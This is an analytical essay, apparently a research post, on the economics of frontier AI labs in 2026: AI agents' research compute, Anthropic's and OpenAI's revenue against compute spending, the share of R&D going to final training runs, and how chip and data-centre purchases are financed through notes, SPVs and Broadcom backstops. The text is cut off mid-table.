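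AI agents, which carry out long tasks largely on their own, have added a new use of compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Together, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The number of experiments per active researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's compute had also grown. The November instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a median of $2,400 a day for October. Over 250 working days, that comes to about $600,000, as much as a well-paid engineer costs, though running the agents costs OpenAI less than its list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the bill for some researchers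 reached $23,000 a day.

These agents are useful, but their success varies by task. They completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at about three quarters of the tasks that involved complex code for serving models. OpenAI expects compute to limit research more as agents remove other bottlenecks, because more ideas and faster coding lead to more experiments that need chips.

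Researchers readily put spare chips to use. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, and researchers working on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity.

How far such agents speed up research, and how much of the credit belongs to the chips behind the experiments, is in dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on confidential data from the company. Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as AP (2026) summarised the result, and METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. He uses a formula in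 which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

where labour includes the work of AI agents. Doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, while doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast. Once AI has made its researchers more productive, a lab therefore has good reason to buy them more compute.

The logic is sound, but Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than from a record of what it bought. Outsiders can't easily check this inference because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

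The formula still gives a rough idea of what a lab would lose by cutting back. If it halved its R&D compute and kept the same labour, its methods would improve 27 percent more slowly. If it also stopped enlarging its final training runs, its models would gain about 0.22 units of capability a year instead of 0.55, based on Ho and colleagues' central figures. That is about 40 percent of the previous pace, which would put the lab at a disadvantage against rivals that had not cut back.

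### OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue since 2023

The table gives You and Bye's figures for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, along with Anthropic's part. The first Anthropic figure is the total minus OpenAI's $2 billion.

| Date | Combined annualised revenue | Of which Anthropic | Combined growth since the previous row, at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | about $0.1 billion | – |
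| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | $1 billion | 3.1 times |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | $9 billion | 4.7 times |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | $65 billion | 7.5 times |

Growth normally slows as companies get larger, but here it sped up twice. You and Bye link the second acceleration to coding agents, which became reliable enough for much more work around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter. You and Bye compare this to ChatGPT's launch, when a modest technical step turned a niche product into a very popular one. Nesov thinks Opus 4.5 was probably trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which would mean that a fairly small training run started one of the fastest rises in revenue on record.

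Growth has since slowed. The two labs' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to about $55 billion, then took about four months to double again. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, after growing 144 percent the quarter before, according to figures from the amended prospectus reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At 47 percent a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.6-fold in a year, about as fast as the two labs' combined revenue grew in 2025.

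Anthropic's compute costs did not slow when its sales did. The first-quarter cost in the next table comes from press reports, and the other figures come from the prospectus. The costs include both training and inference.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Compute cost | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | about $3 billion | about $1.60 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | about $2.10 |
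| Third | $17 billion | nearly $10 billion | about $1.70 |

Between the first two quarters, compute spending nearly doubled and revenue grew 2.5-fold. In the third quarter, spending grew by almost the same factor, but revenue grew only 1.5-fold. An elasticity estimated from the first change would be well above 1, and one estimated from the second would be well below. Part of the difference comes from the price of compute. Anthropic bought some of its third-quarter capacity under short-term contracts, which its prospectus says cost "significantly more" than multi-year deals, so its computing power grew less than its spending. Anthropic also gave this expensive compute as the main reason for its $567 million operating loss that quarter, after a $974 million profit the quarter before. However, the $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations would have been enough to cause a loss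 on their own.

Lower prices account for little of the slowdown. Anthropic estimates that contractual discounts and price cuts on new model versions reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown 52 percent instead of 47 percent. The true effect was probably smaller, because some customers use more when the price falls.

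Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have put pressure on Anthropic. Over a longer period, such pressure could weaken the link between compute and revenue much more. If a lab cuts its prices by 20 percent, its customers must buy 25 percent more to keep revenue level, and serving them takes 25 percent more chips unless the new model needs less compute to run.

### Better models, wider adoption or more chips?

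Some of the rise in sales after a new release would have happened without the new model, because companies take time to approve a product, connect it to their systems and teach their staff to use it. You and Bye expect revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving. If the two labs' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year in 2027 and progress then stops, they think AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry.

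Adoption of this kind needs chips to serve the new customers, but it doesn't need a larger training run. It also runs out, usually after a few years, so a lab that mistakes it for the effect of better models will expect too much from its next training run. Timing helps somewhat to distinguish the two, because revenue should jump soon after a better model is released, while adoption should continue between releases. But labs release models so often that there is rarely a long enough gap to see the difference.

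Serving capacity links revenue to compute more directly, because a lab can't sell more usage than its chips can serve. Suppose customers want 130 units of usage at the current price and the lab can serve 100. Adding 10% more inference chips then raises revenue by 10%, and revenue keeps growing in proportion to chips until capacity reaches 130. Up to that point, the elasticity of revenue with respect to inference compute is exactly 1, even if the models stay the same. Beyond it, more chips add no revenue until the lab improves its models, finds new customers or lowers its prices.

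A shortage of inference chips could be why OpenAI's revenue kept pace with its gigawatts of compute from 2023 to 2025. That would support Sarah Friar's view that compute limits sales, but it wouldn't show that larger training runs pay for themselves, because a lab could run short of inference chips even if its latest training run wasn't worth the money.

Some of Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 suggests it was short of chips. It paid extra for short-term capacity and may also have paid well over the usual price for capacity from SpaceX. Across the industry, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30 percent by May, and Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes. But Anthropic also cut its own prices, which a company that can't serve all its customers has little reason to do. Perhaps the new versions of its models were cheaper to run, or large customers won discounts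 by committing early. Capacity may also have limited sales only at busy hours or for some models, while competition kept prices down elsewhere.

### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

Compute alone does not determine revenue. Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly just over 40 percent of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, but its annualised revenue rose from about a sixth of OpenAI's at the end of 2024 to a little under half at the end of 2025. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $30 billion and OpenAI's was about $25 billion. By August, Anthropic's was $65 billion and OpenAI's was $40 billion.

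Some of this comes from how revenue and compute are measured. Booking OpenAI's sales gross could have put it back ahead in the spring, but would not have closed the gap in August. A full year's cloud bill also understates the capacity a fast-growing lab has by December. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic's capacity at that point was nearly three quarters of OpenAI's. Even so, Anthropic passed OpenAI with fewer chips and much lower total spending.

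How Anthropic used its compute seems to have mattered more. Ho and colleagues summarize each model's capability in a single number that predicts most benchmark scores well, but Claude models tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrated on code. Coding turned out to be the skill businesses would pay the most for in early 2026, and coding agents use far more tokens than chats do. OpenAI also uses part of its inference compute to serve the many ChatGPT users who don't pay.

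More efficient training may also have helped. McCandlish says that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it can't see their data. A lab that gets more capability from each operation has more effective compute than you would expect from its cloud spending, so part of Anthropic's success is compatible with a strong link between effective compute and revenue. No outsider can measure the two labs' efficiency well enough to say how large that part is, and inferring it from their sales would be circular.

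Anthropic's compute spending rose after its revenue did. In the third quarter of 2026 it was nearly $40 billion at a yearly rate, about 80 percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend in 2026. The ratio for that quarter alone may be lower, because OpenAI's spending probably rose during the year. Revenue therefore seems to have driven compute spending at least as much as the reverse.

xAI shows the reverse case, a lab with plenty of chips and few sales. Epoch AI estimates that it used 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, perhaps more than half of Anthropic's total. Its annualised revenue was below $1 billion before SpaceX acquired it, compared with Anthropic's $9 billion. Anthropic now pays SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for the use of some of that hardware.

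## How much of a lab's revenue reaches training?

Anthropic had $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $9.7 billion, according to figures Epoch AI compiled from reports in The Information. Costs other than training used up all of the revenue, so investors in effect paid for all of the training. In the first nine months of 2026, revenue covered nearly all of the company's costs, including training.

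The 2025 figures come from the "optimistic" version of the projections Anthropic made that December, and Epoch AI calls its breakdown somewhat speculative. The revenue projection, at least, was close to the $4.585 billion Anthropic later reported in its prospectus.

### One dollar of sales in 2025

Epoch AI infers from a reported gross margin of 40 percent that running Claude for customers cost about 60 cents of each dollar of revenue. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for a lab is mostly inference.

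The cloud providers that resold Claude kept about another 8 cents of each dollar, averaged over all sales. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* notes that Anthropic books this cut under sales and marketing, so it doesn't lower the gross margin. The cut was much larger on the sales that went through a provider. Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* quotes a report in The Information that Anthropic paid Amazon a "substantially higher percentage" than the 20 percent OpenAI paid Microsoft. If the other providers also took more than 20 percent, less than $1.8 billion of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through cloud providers.

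That left 32 cents. Staff, marketing, offices and all other non-compute costs came to about 56 cents, so Anthropic was 24 cents short before it paid for R&D compute, which cost another 91 cents.

The order of these deductions is partly a choice, because staff costs include the researchers who develop the models. But even if Anthropic had spent nothing on staff or sales, the money left after paying for inference would have covered only 44 percent of its R&D compute.

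Two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, were further from covering their costs with revenue. Both published detailed accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax spent $2.68 on R&D compute for each dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $6.78 in the first half of that year.

### What changed in 2026

The table compares Epoch AI's figures for 2025 with those in Anthropic's amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026). The other costs for 2026 are total expenses minus compute.

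| | 2025 | Share of revenue | January–September 2026 | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | 100% | $33.2 billion | 100% |
| All compute | $6.8 billion | 151% | $18.8 billion | 57% |
| Staff, sales and other costs | $2.9 billion | 64% | $15.7 billion | 47% |
| Loss | $5.2 billion | 116% | $1.3 billion | 4% |

The 2025 and 2026 figures use slightly different definitions. For 2025, compute is the sum of two leaked figures, one for training and one for inference, and the loss excludes depreciation, interest and tax. For 2026, compute is a single line in the accounts, "compute and infrastructure", and the loss is an operating loss.

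The prospectus also allows a comparison over time using a single definition of compute costs. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives compute and infrastructure costs of $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025, when revenue was $2.545 billion. On that basis, compute fell from 172 percent of revenue to 57 percent in a year, an even steeper drop than the table suggests. Compute spending rose 4.3-fold, but revenue rose thirteenfold.

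The leaked figures also fit the prospectus reasonably well. Subtracting the $4.381 billion from the leaked total for 2025 leaves about $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter, a plausible increase from about $2 billion in the third.

Compute's share of revenue fell from about 71 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 48 percent in the second, then rose to 58 percent in the third. The first-quarter figure is derived from the half-year total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), which implies a compute cost of about $3.3 billion for that quarter, somewhat more than earlier press reports suggested.

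How much of the $18.8 billion compute bill went to R&D depends on the gross margin. At 2025's 40 percent margin, inference alone would have cost $19.9 billion, more than the whole bill, so the margin must have risen. If R&D compute did not fall below its 2025 pace, the margin was at least 53 percent.

It was probably higher than that. Galileo Research (2026) relays an outside estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, that Anthropic's margin on inference rose from 38 percent to more than 70 percent as its annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $44 billion. If the margin had been 70 percent for the whole nine months, inference would have cost about $10 billion, leaving $8.8 billion for R&D compute, or 27 cents of each dollar of revenue. At 60 percent, R&D would have received 17 cents.

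With a 70 percent margin, R&D compute's share of revenue fell by more than two thirds from 2025, while annualized spending on it nearly tripled. Sales paid for almost all of that spending this time. By Sacra's figures, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used during the nine months, compared with a $2 billion shortfall a year earlier. Of the company's $104 billion net loss for the same period, $94 billion came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar financing, which didn't use any cash.

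Revenue may not keep growing so much faster than compute spending. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If those rates held, Anthropic would be spending more on compute than OpenAI in about a year. Anthropic's revenue grew in the third quarter at a rate equivalent to 4.6-fold a year. If its revenue and compute spending both kept growing at their current rates, compute's share of revenue would fall only from 58 percent to about 50 percent over the next year.

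### Profitable models and unprofitable labs

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, have both argued that individual models make money even when their companies don't. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* describes a simplified example from Amodei in which each model earns twice what it cost to train.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $2 billion the next year, after the cost of serving customers. During that year the lab spends $3 billion on a successor, so it loses $1 billion overall. The successor earns $6 billion the year after, but the lab spends $9 billion on a third model and loses $3 billion. The lab's losses grow even though each of the first two models earned twice what it cost to develop.

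If each model returns m times its development cost and development costs grow by a factor of g each year, then

profit = (m − g) × last year's development cost

With m at 2, the lab loses money as long as its development budget more than doubles each year, and makes money once growth falls below that, even if the individual models don't improve. But m must not fall when the lab slows its spending growth, which is far from certain if its rivals don't slow theirs. Dubach points out two other risks. A large investment may produce a disappointing model that never earns back its cost, and open-weight competitors may shorten the time a lab can charge a premium.

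In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) worked with Azeem Azhar's newsletter, Exponential View, to test the claim on GPT-5. They could not separate GPT-5's sales from OpenAI's other sales, so they counted all of the company's sales from GPT-5's release on August 7, 2025 to GPT-5.2's release on December 11. The table gives their estimates as revised in March 2026.

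| Item | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion | Smooth growth from just over $1 billion in July to $1.7 billion in December |
| Inference | $4 billion | Inference costs rise in proportion to revenue |
| Staff | $1 billion | 40 percent of staff costs go to running models |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion | Spending has grown with revenue since 2024 |
| Legal, offices and administration | $0.2 billion | Spending is 1.6 to 2 times its 2024 level |
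| R&D before launch | $5 billion | Work on GPT-5 began after the release of o3 in April |

Subtracting inference costs from revenue leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion, a margin of around 30 percent. After its other running costs, OpenAI roughly broke even. Sevilla and colleagues estimate its operating margin at −5 percent, with a 90 percent range from −30 to 10 percent. They exclude the roughly one-fifth of revenue that OpenAI owed Microsoft because they consider it a split of the proceeds between the two companies, not a cost of running models. Including it would have put OpenAI clearly at a loss.

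GPT-5 therefore earned back only about 40 percent of the $5 billion, even on the generous measure of gross profit. At $0.5 billion a month, it would have needed ten months to recover it all, but it lasted only four. Sevilla and colleagues attribute its short life to competition, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably surpassed it within three months.

Some of the assumptions could easily be wrong. The 40 percent for staff is meant to match inference's share of OpenAI's compute, but the revised figures imply this share was closer to half, which would add about $0.3 billion to the running costs. The R&D period is also arbitrary. It leaves out the earlier reasoning models that GPT-5 built on and charges GPT-5 for research that will also help its successors. Sevilla and colleagues extended the calculation through February 2026 to include GPT-5.2 and got about $4 billion of gross profit and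 more than $7 billion of R&D, a gap that three more months of sales might have closed.

Serving free users greatly lowers OpenAI's gross margin. According to The Information, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2025 on inference for paying customers and nearly as much on inference for free users. Its gross margin that year would have been about 65 percent if only inference for paying customers were counted. OpenAI presumably serves free users because some will pay later or see advertisements, so this spending resembles marketing.

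Anthropic's 2026 results fit Amodei's argument much better. After paying for all its compute, including compute for developing future models, Anthropic had $14.4 billion left from nine months of sales. Its 2025 expenses other than inference totaled $7 billion. Even if all of that counted as R&D, the return would already be about two to one. Some of the revenue came from models that Anthropic mostly developed in 2026, so the costs and returns match only loosely. But the margin for error is large, and the GPT-5 result seems a poor guide to a lab whose sales grow thirteenfold in a year.

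### Final training runs

Most R&D compute does not go into the models that customers use. OpenAI spent just under $7 billion on compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that $1.8 billion of this went to inference and $5 billion to R&D. Final training runs cost about $0.5 billion.

The total comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the final quarter. The documents listed $1 billion of research compute that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, and so counted $2 billion of actual spending. Without that adjustment, R&D compute would be $4 billion, and final runs would still be only about an eighth of it.

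Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5, the most expensive of the models, by multiplying the size of the cluster by the length of the run and the price of a chip-hour. It used ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 an hour. Values near the middle give roughly $400 million, so GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the estimated spending on final runs.

Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They matched each company's spending to the models it released about a quarter later, because a lab pays for most of a model's development before release.

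| Lab | Yearly R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (October 2024 – September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (July 2024 – June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

A lab that follows other labs should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from those labs which methods work. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2 percent, though Denain and Wu treat this as a lower bound because they couldn't remove Hailuo's experiments from the R&D total.

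All of these figures are shares of spending. Final training runs account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently when jobs fail and chips sit idle between tests.

If Anthropic spent 27 cents per dollar of revenue on R&D compute in 2026, and a tenth of that on final training runs, it spent less than 3 cents per dollar of revenue on those runs. OpenAI spent about 13 cents per dollar of revenue on final training runs in 2024.

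### How many operations a billion dollars buys

The number of operations a lab can buy depends on the price of a chip-hour and on utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the work actually achieves:

operations = (dollars ÷ price per hour) × 3,600 seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Epoch AI treats $2 an hour as a typical price for renting an H100 in 2024. At that price, $1 billion buys 500 million H100-hours. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so at 40 percent utilisation, $1 billion buys about 7 × 10²⁶ operations.

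Chip rental prices had risen 30 percent by May 2026. The same rise from $2 would bring the price of an H100-hour to $2.60, and $1 billion would then buy 5.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic may have paid SpaceX much more than $2.60 an hour. Clawdbytes (2026), summarising Epoch AI, puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Dividing the full $15 billion a year by Colossus 1's capacity alone gives $5.70 per H100-equivalent hour. The true price must be lower, because the deal also includes some of Colossus 2.

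Utilisation of 40 percent is also optimistic. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and less for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks. The table shows how many operations $1 billion buys under different assumptions.

| Price per H100-hour | 40% utilisation | 25% utilisation | 10% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 7.1 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
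| $2.60 | 5.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| $5.70 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.6 × 10²⁶ |

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, more than most Claude models of 2026 used, would cost about $180 million at $2.60 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilisation, or $290 million at 25 percent. Even the higher figure is less than 1 percent of the nearly $40 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter. A model trained mostly with reinforcement learning might reach only 10 percent utilisation, and the same number of operations would then cost about $730 million, four times as much as at 40 percent.

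These prices also make Anthropic's small training runs easier to reconcile with its large R&D budget. If the lab spent about $12 billion a year on R&D compute and used a tenth of it for final runs, it could pay for four to six runs of 10²⁶ operations each. That is roughly what one would expect from a lab that releases several models a year, and it would leave more than $10 billion for other R&D compute.

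### Selling compute or giving it to researchers

A lab can't add much computing capacity within a year unless it pays high prices, so compute that goes to customers is mostly unavailable for research. Forlini describes software that Anthropic spent years building to assign work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. This software makes it easier to move chips between customers and researchers, though interrupting a large training run every afternoon to free chips for customers would slow it down.

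When customers are waiting for compute, using it for research costs a lab far more than the rent on the chips. At a gross margin of 70 percent, an H100-hour that costs $2.60 to rent brings in about $8.70 of sales. The lab pays the rent either way, so giving that hour to a researcher means losing the $8.70, and the research must eventually bring in more than three times the rent to be worth it. A lab with spare capacity loses no sales by running experiments, so almost any useful one is worth running.

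Demand for compute has often exceeded supply in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even with record capital expenditure, the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet all demand. A lab that is short of compute can raise prices, limit usage or take chips away from research. Limiting usage may send customers to a rival, while the harm from cutting research appears months later, when the next model is worse than it could have been. A company under pressure to report good quarterly figures may therefore be tempted to cut research.

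Researchers are also using more of the inference capacity that serves paying customers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had been doubling roughly every month. Another six months at that rate would multiply this use by 64, but OpenAI would almost certainly have to ration it before then.

The split between sales and research depends largely on forecasts a lab made long before. Stellar Moments, summarising Amodei's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports his view that a lab's profit depends mainly on its prediction of demand. A lab that overestimates demand is unprofitable but has plenty of compute for research, while one that underestimates it makes a profit but has too little.

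Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and a loss in the third, which fits this account, although charges for donations also contributed to the loss. Sales grew faster than compute in the second quarter, and Anthropic then bought more compute. The second-quarter profit may therefore have partly reflected a shortage of chips, and Anthropic might have spent some of that money on research if more compute had been available.

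## How do labs get compute that their revenue cannot yet pay for?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, more than eight times Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The estimate is for an American site that a hyperscaler (one of the few companies with the largest computing infrastructure) owns and fills with Nvidia's GB200 systems. On Epoch AI's assumptions about prices and usage, the site costs $0.9 billion a year to run, including about $0.6 billion for electricity.

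Epoch AI compares the two costs by converting the upfront one into a yearly figure that accounts for the cost of capital and how long each asset lasts. Each upfront dollar becomes 24 cents a year for servers and networking, and 13 cents a year for the building. The total is $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, 60 percent of it for servers. Dividing the servers' yearly cost by 0.24 gives an upfront cost of about $21 billion, or 56 percent of the upfront total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a higher upfront cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware.

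The yearly cost would be about $13 billion if the IT equipment stayed useful for three years, and $7 billion if it stayed useful for seven.

Labs raise part of the money by selling shares and borrowing. Other companies borrow much of the rest, use it to buy chips or build data centres, and recover the cost from payments that the labs have promised to make over several years.

### Private shares, notes and the stock market

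In a private share sale, a company issues new shares to investors it has chosen. Anthropic raised $65 billion this way in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion including the new money, so the investors received about 6.7 percent of the company (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic pays no interest on this money and never has to repay it, but its existing owners gave up part of any future profit. At a lower valuation, they would have given up a larger share for the same money. In early November, 吕 cited market reports that OpenAI had cut the target for its next round from $30 billion to $20 billion and the valuation it hoped for from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

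A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. If the company does well, the lender gets shares instead of being repaid in cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, regards Anthropic's notes as already converted in practice. He therefore dismisses the company's $80 billion loss for the first half of 2026, which came mostly from revaluing the notes. By his reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand.

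Anthropic therefore had plenty of cash while other companies were borrowing to buy its chips. But $131 billion would pay for only about 3.5 gigawatts of data centres, and a lab that spent it all this way would have no reserve if sales fell.

Anthropic can also borrow from its suppliers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a March 2026 agreement with Broadcom, which helps Google develop its AI chips. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of cash for chip rent, and Anthropic can't use them for anything else. The notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. Each quarter, Broadcom adds the interest to the debt instead of collecting it. At 9 percent, a dollar of rent deferred for five years would become $1.56 of debt.

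Google and Amazon attach conditions to some of their funding. Google can tie $30 billion to Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon ties some of its funding to units of computing capacity. The published contracts omit the targets.

Anthropic raised $91.6 billion before fees when it went public in November 2026. The whole offering was 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or $93.5 billion, and the rest of the money went to shareholders who were selling. Two days before trading started, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had described an offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, worth at most $64 billion before any extra shares for the underwriters.

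Seven companies also bought $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. All seven supply chips, memory or cloud computing, so they stand to gain sales as well as investment returns if Anthropic grows. Together, the two sales brought Anthropic $117.6 billion, enough to pay in full for building about three gigawatts of computing capacity. In early November, investors were reportedly considering valuing Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, the new shares would amount to about 8 percent of the company.

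### The $34.5 billion chip financing

The investment firm Apollo (2026) announced in June that it was leading a $35 billion financing of chips for Anthropic, joined by Blackstone and several global banks. One of Apollo's partners called it the largest private financing ever. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) gives the exact amount as $34.5 billion and explains how the deal works.

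The money pays for more than a gigawatt of systems built around TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The systems will belong to AI XPV Platform, not to Google or Anthropic. AI XPV Platform is a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up only for a particular transaction. It borrows from investors, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt, and the racks serve as collateral if Anthropic stops paying. Because the SPV holds only the lease, the racks and the debt, lenders can see exactly which payments and equipment they are relying on.

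The investors release the money in stages. Epoch AI expects about 16 releases over a little more than a year, timed to the arrival of the racks, with around $24 billion paid out by summer 2027. Apollo describes a "multi-year draw schedule", so the last of the money may come later. Because the money arrives in stages, the SPV never owes much more than its equipment originally cost.

The lease lets Anthropic make yearly payments instead of one large purchase. If Treasury yields, the rates at which the US government borrows, are about 4 percent, the average interest rate on the debt is about 6 percent. Repaying $34.5 billion at that rate in five equal yearly payments would take about $8.2 billion a year, or $41 billion in total. Anthropic's actual payments will follow a different schedule, so these figures are only a rough guide to their size.

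The debt has three tranches, or portions with different terms.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Place in the queue | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above Treasury yields | Ahead of B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Ahead of B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

A backstop is a stronger company's promise to cover part of lenders' losses. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Sale proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom then pays what they are still owed, reportedly up to $29 billion. The B lenders get only what is left from the sale.

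The next table works through three possible sales, assuming for simplicity that the whole $34.5 billion is outstanding when Anthropic defaults. In practice the debt should always be smaller, because Anthropic will be repaying the cost of the first racks while the last ones arrive.

| The racks sell for | A1 and A2 receive from the sale | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lose | B loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
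| $33 billion | $30 billion | nothing | nothing | $1.5 billion |
| $15 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion | nothing | $4.5 billion |
| nothing | nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

### What is Broadcom's backstop worth?

The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. This gap reflects more than the value of Broadcom's backstop, because the A2 lenders are also repaid first, which would make their loan safer even without Broadcom.

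To separate the two effects, we would need the interest rate on a loan that came first in the queue but had no backstop, and the deal doesn't include one. If that rate were 7 percent, the backstop would be worth 1.25 points (7 minus 5.75) and coming first would be worth 1.5 points (8.5 minus 7). Lenders shouldn't charge more for a better place in the queue, so the missing rate can't be above 8.5 percent. The backstop is therefore worth at most 2.75 points, or $660 million a year on $24 billion.

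The less the racks would sell for after a default, the closer the true value is to this limit. Being repaid first would not help the A2 lenders if the racks were worthless, so the backstop would account for almost the whole gap. If the racks kept most of their value, those lenders would be fairly safe without the backstop, and it would be worth much less. AI chips lose value quickly as better ones come out, and the B tranche absorbs only the first 13 percent of losses, so I would guess the backstop explains most of the gap.

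The limit applies only to the interest rate on this deal, though. The B lenders supplied only $4.5 billion. Without Broadcom, investors might have demanded more than 8.5 percent to lend all $34.5 billion, or refused to lend it. The B lenders may also benefit from Broadcom's involvement, since Broadcom could take over the lease and keep paying the rent. Its support could therefore be worth more to Anthropic than the difference in interest rates suggests.

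In a larger deal later, on October 26, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) agreed to provide $63 billion through a new SPV. The SPV will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. This debt also has a senior and a junior part. Broadcom promises to support the value of the equipment, up to an amount equal to the senior part. Blackstone is the only committed lender for the junior part.

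The June deal was the first on a platform that Broadcom and its partners designed to support more than 20 gigawatts of compute for Anthropic and OpenAI through 2028 (Broadcom, 2026). At the typical prices given by Epoch AI, servers and networking for 20 gigawatts would cost nearly $500 billion.

### Borrowing to build the data centres

The TPUs also need buildings and power. Five data-centre projects for Anthropic have raised about $15.2 billion of debt, mostly before the sites could earn any rent. Each project has its own project company, which borrows from investors, builds the data centre and leases it to Fluidstack, a cloud company. Fluidstack then leases the capacity to Anthropic. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for each project, and the last column is calculated from them. IT capacity is the power available to computing equipment.

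| Project | Sponsor | IT capacity | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
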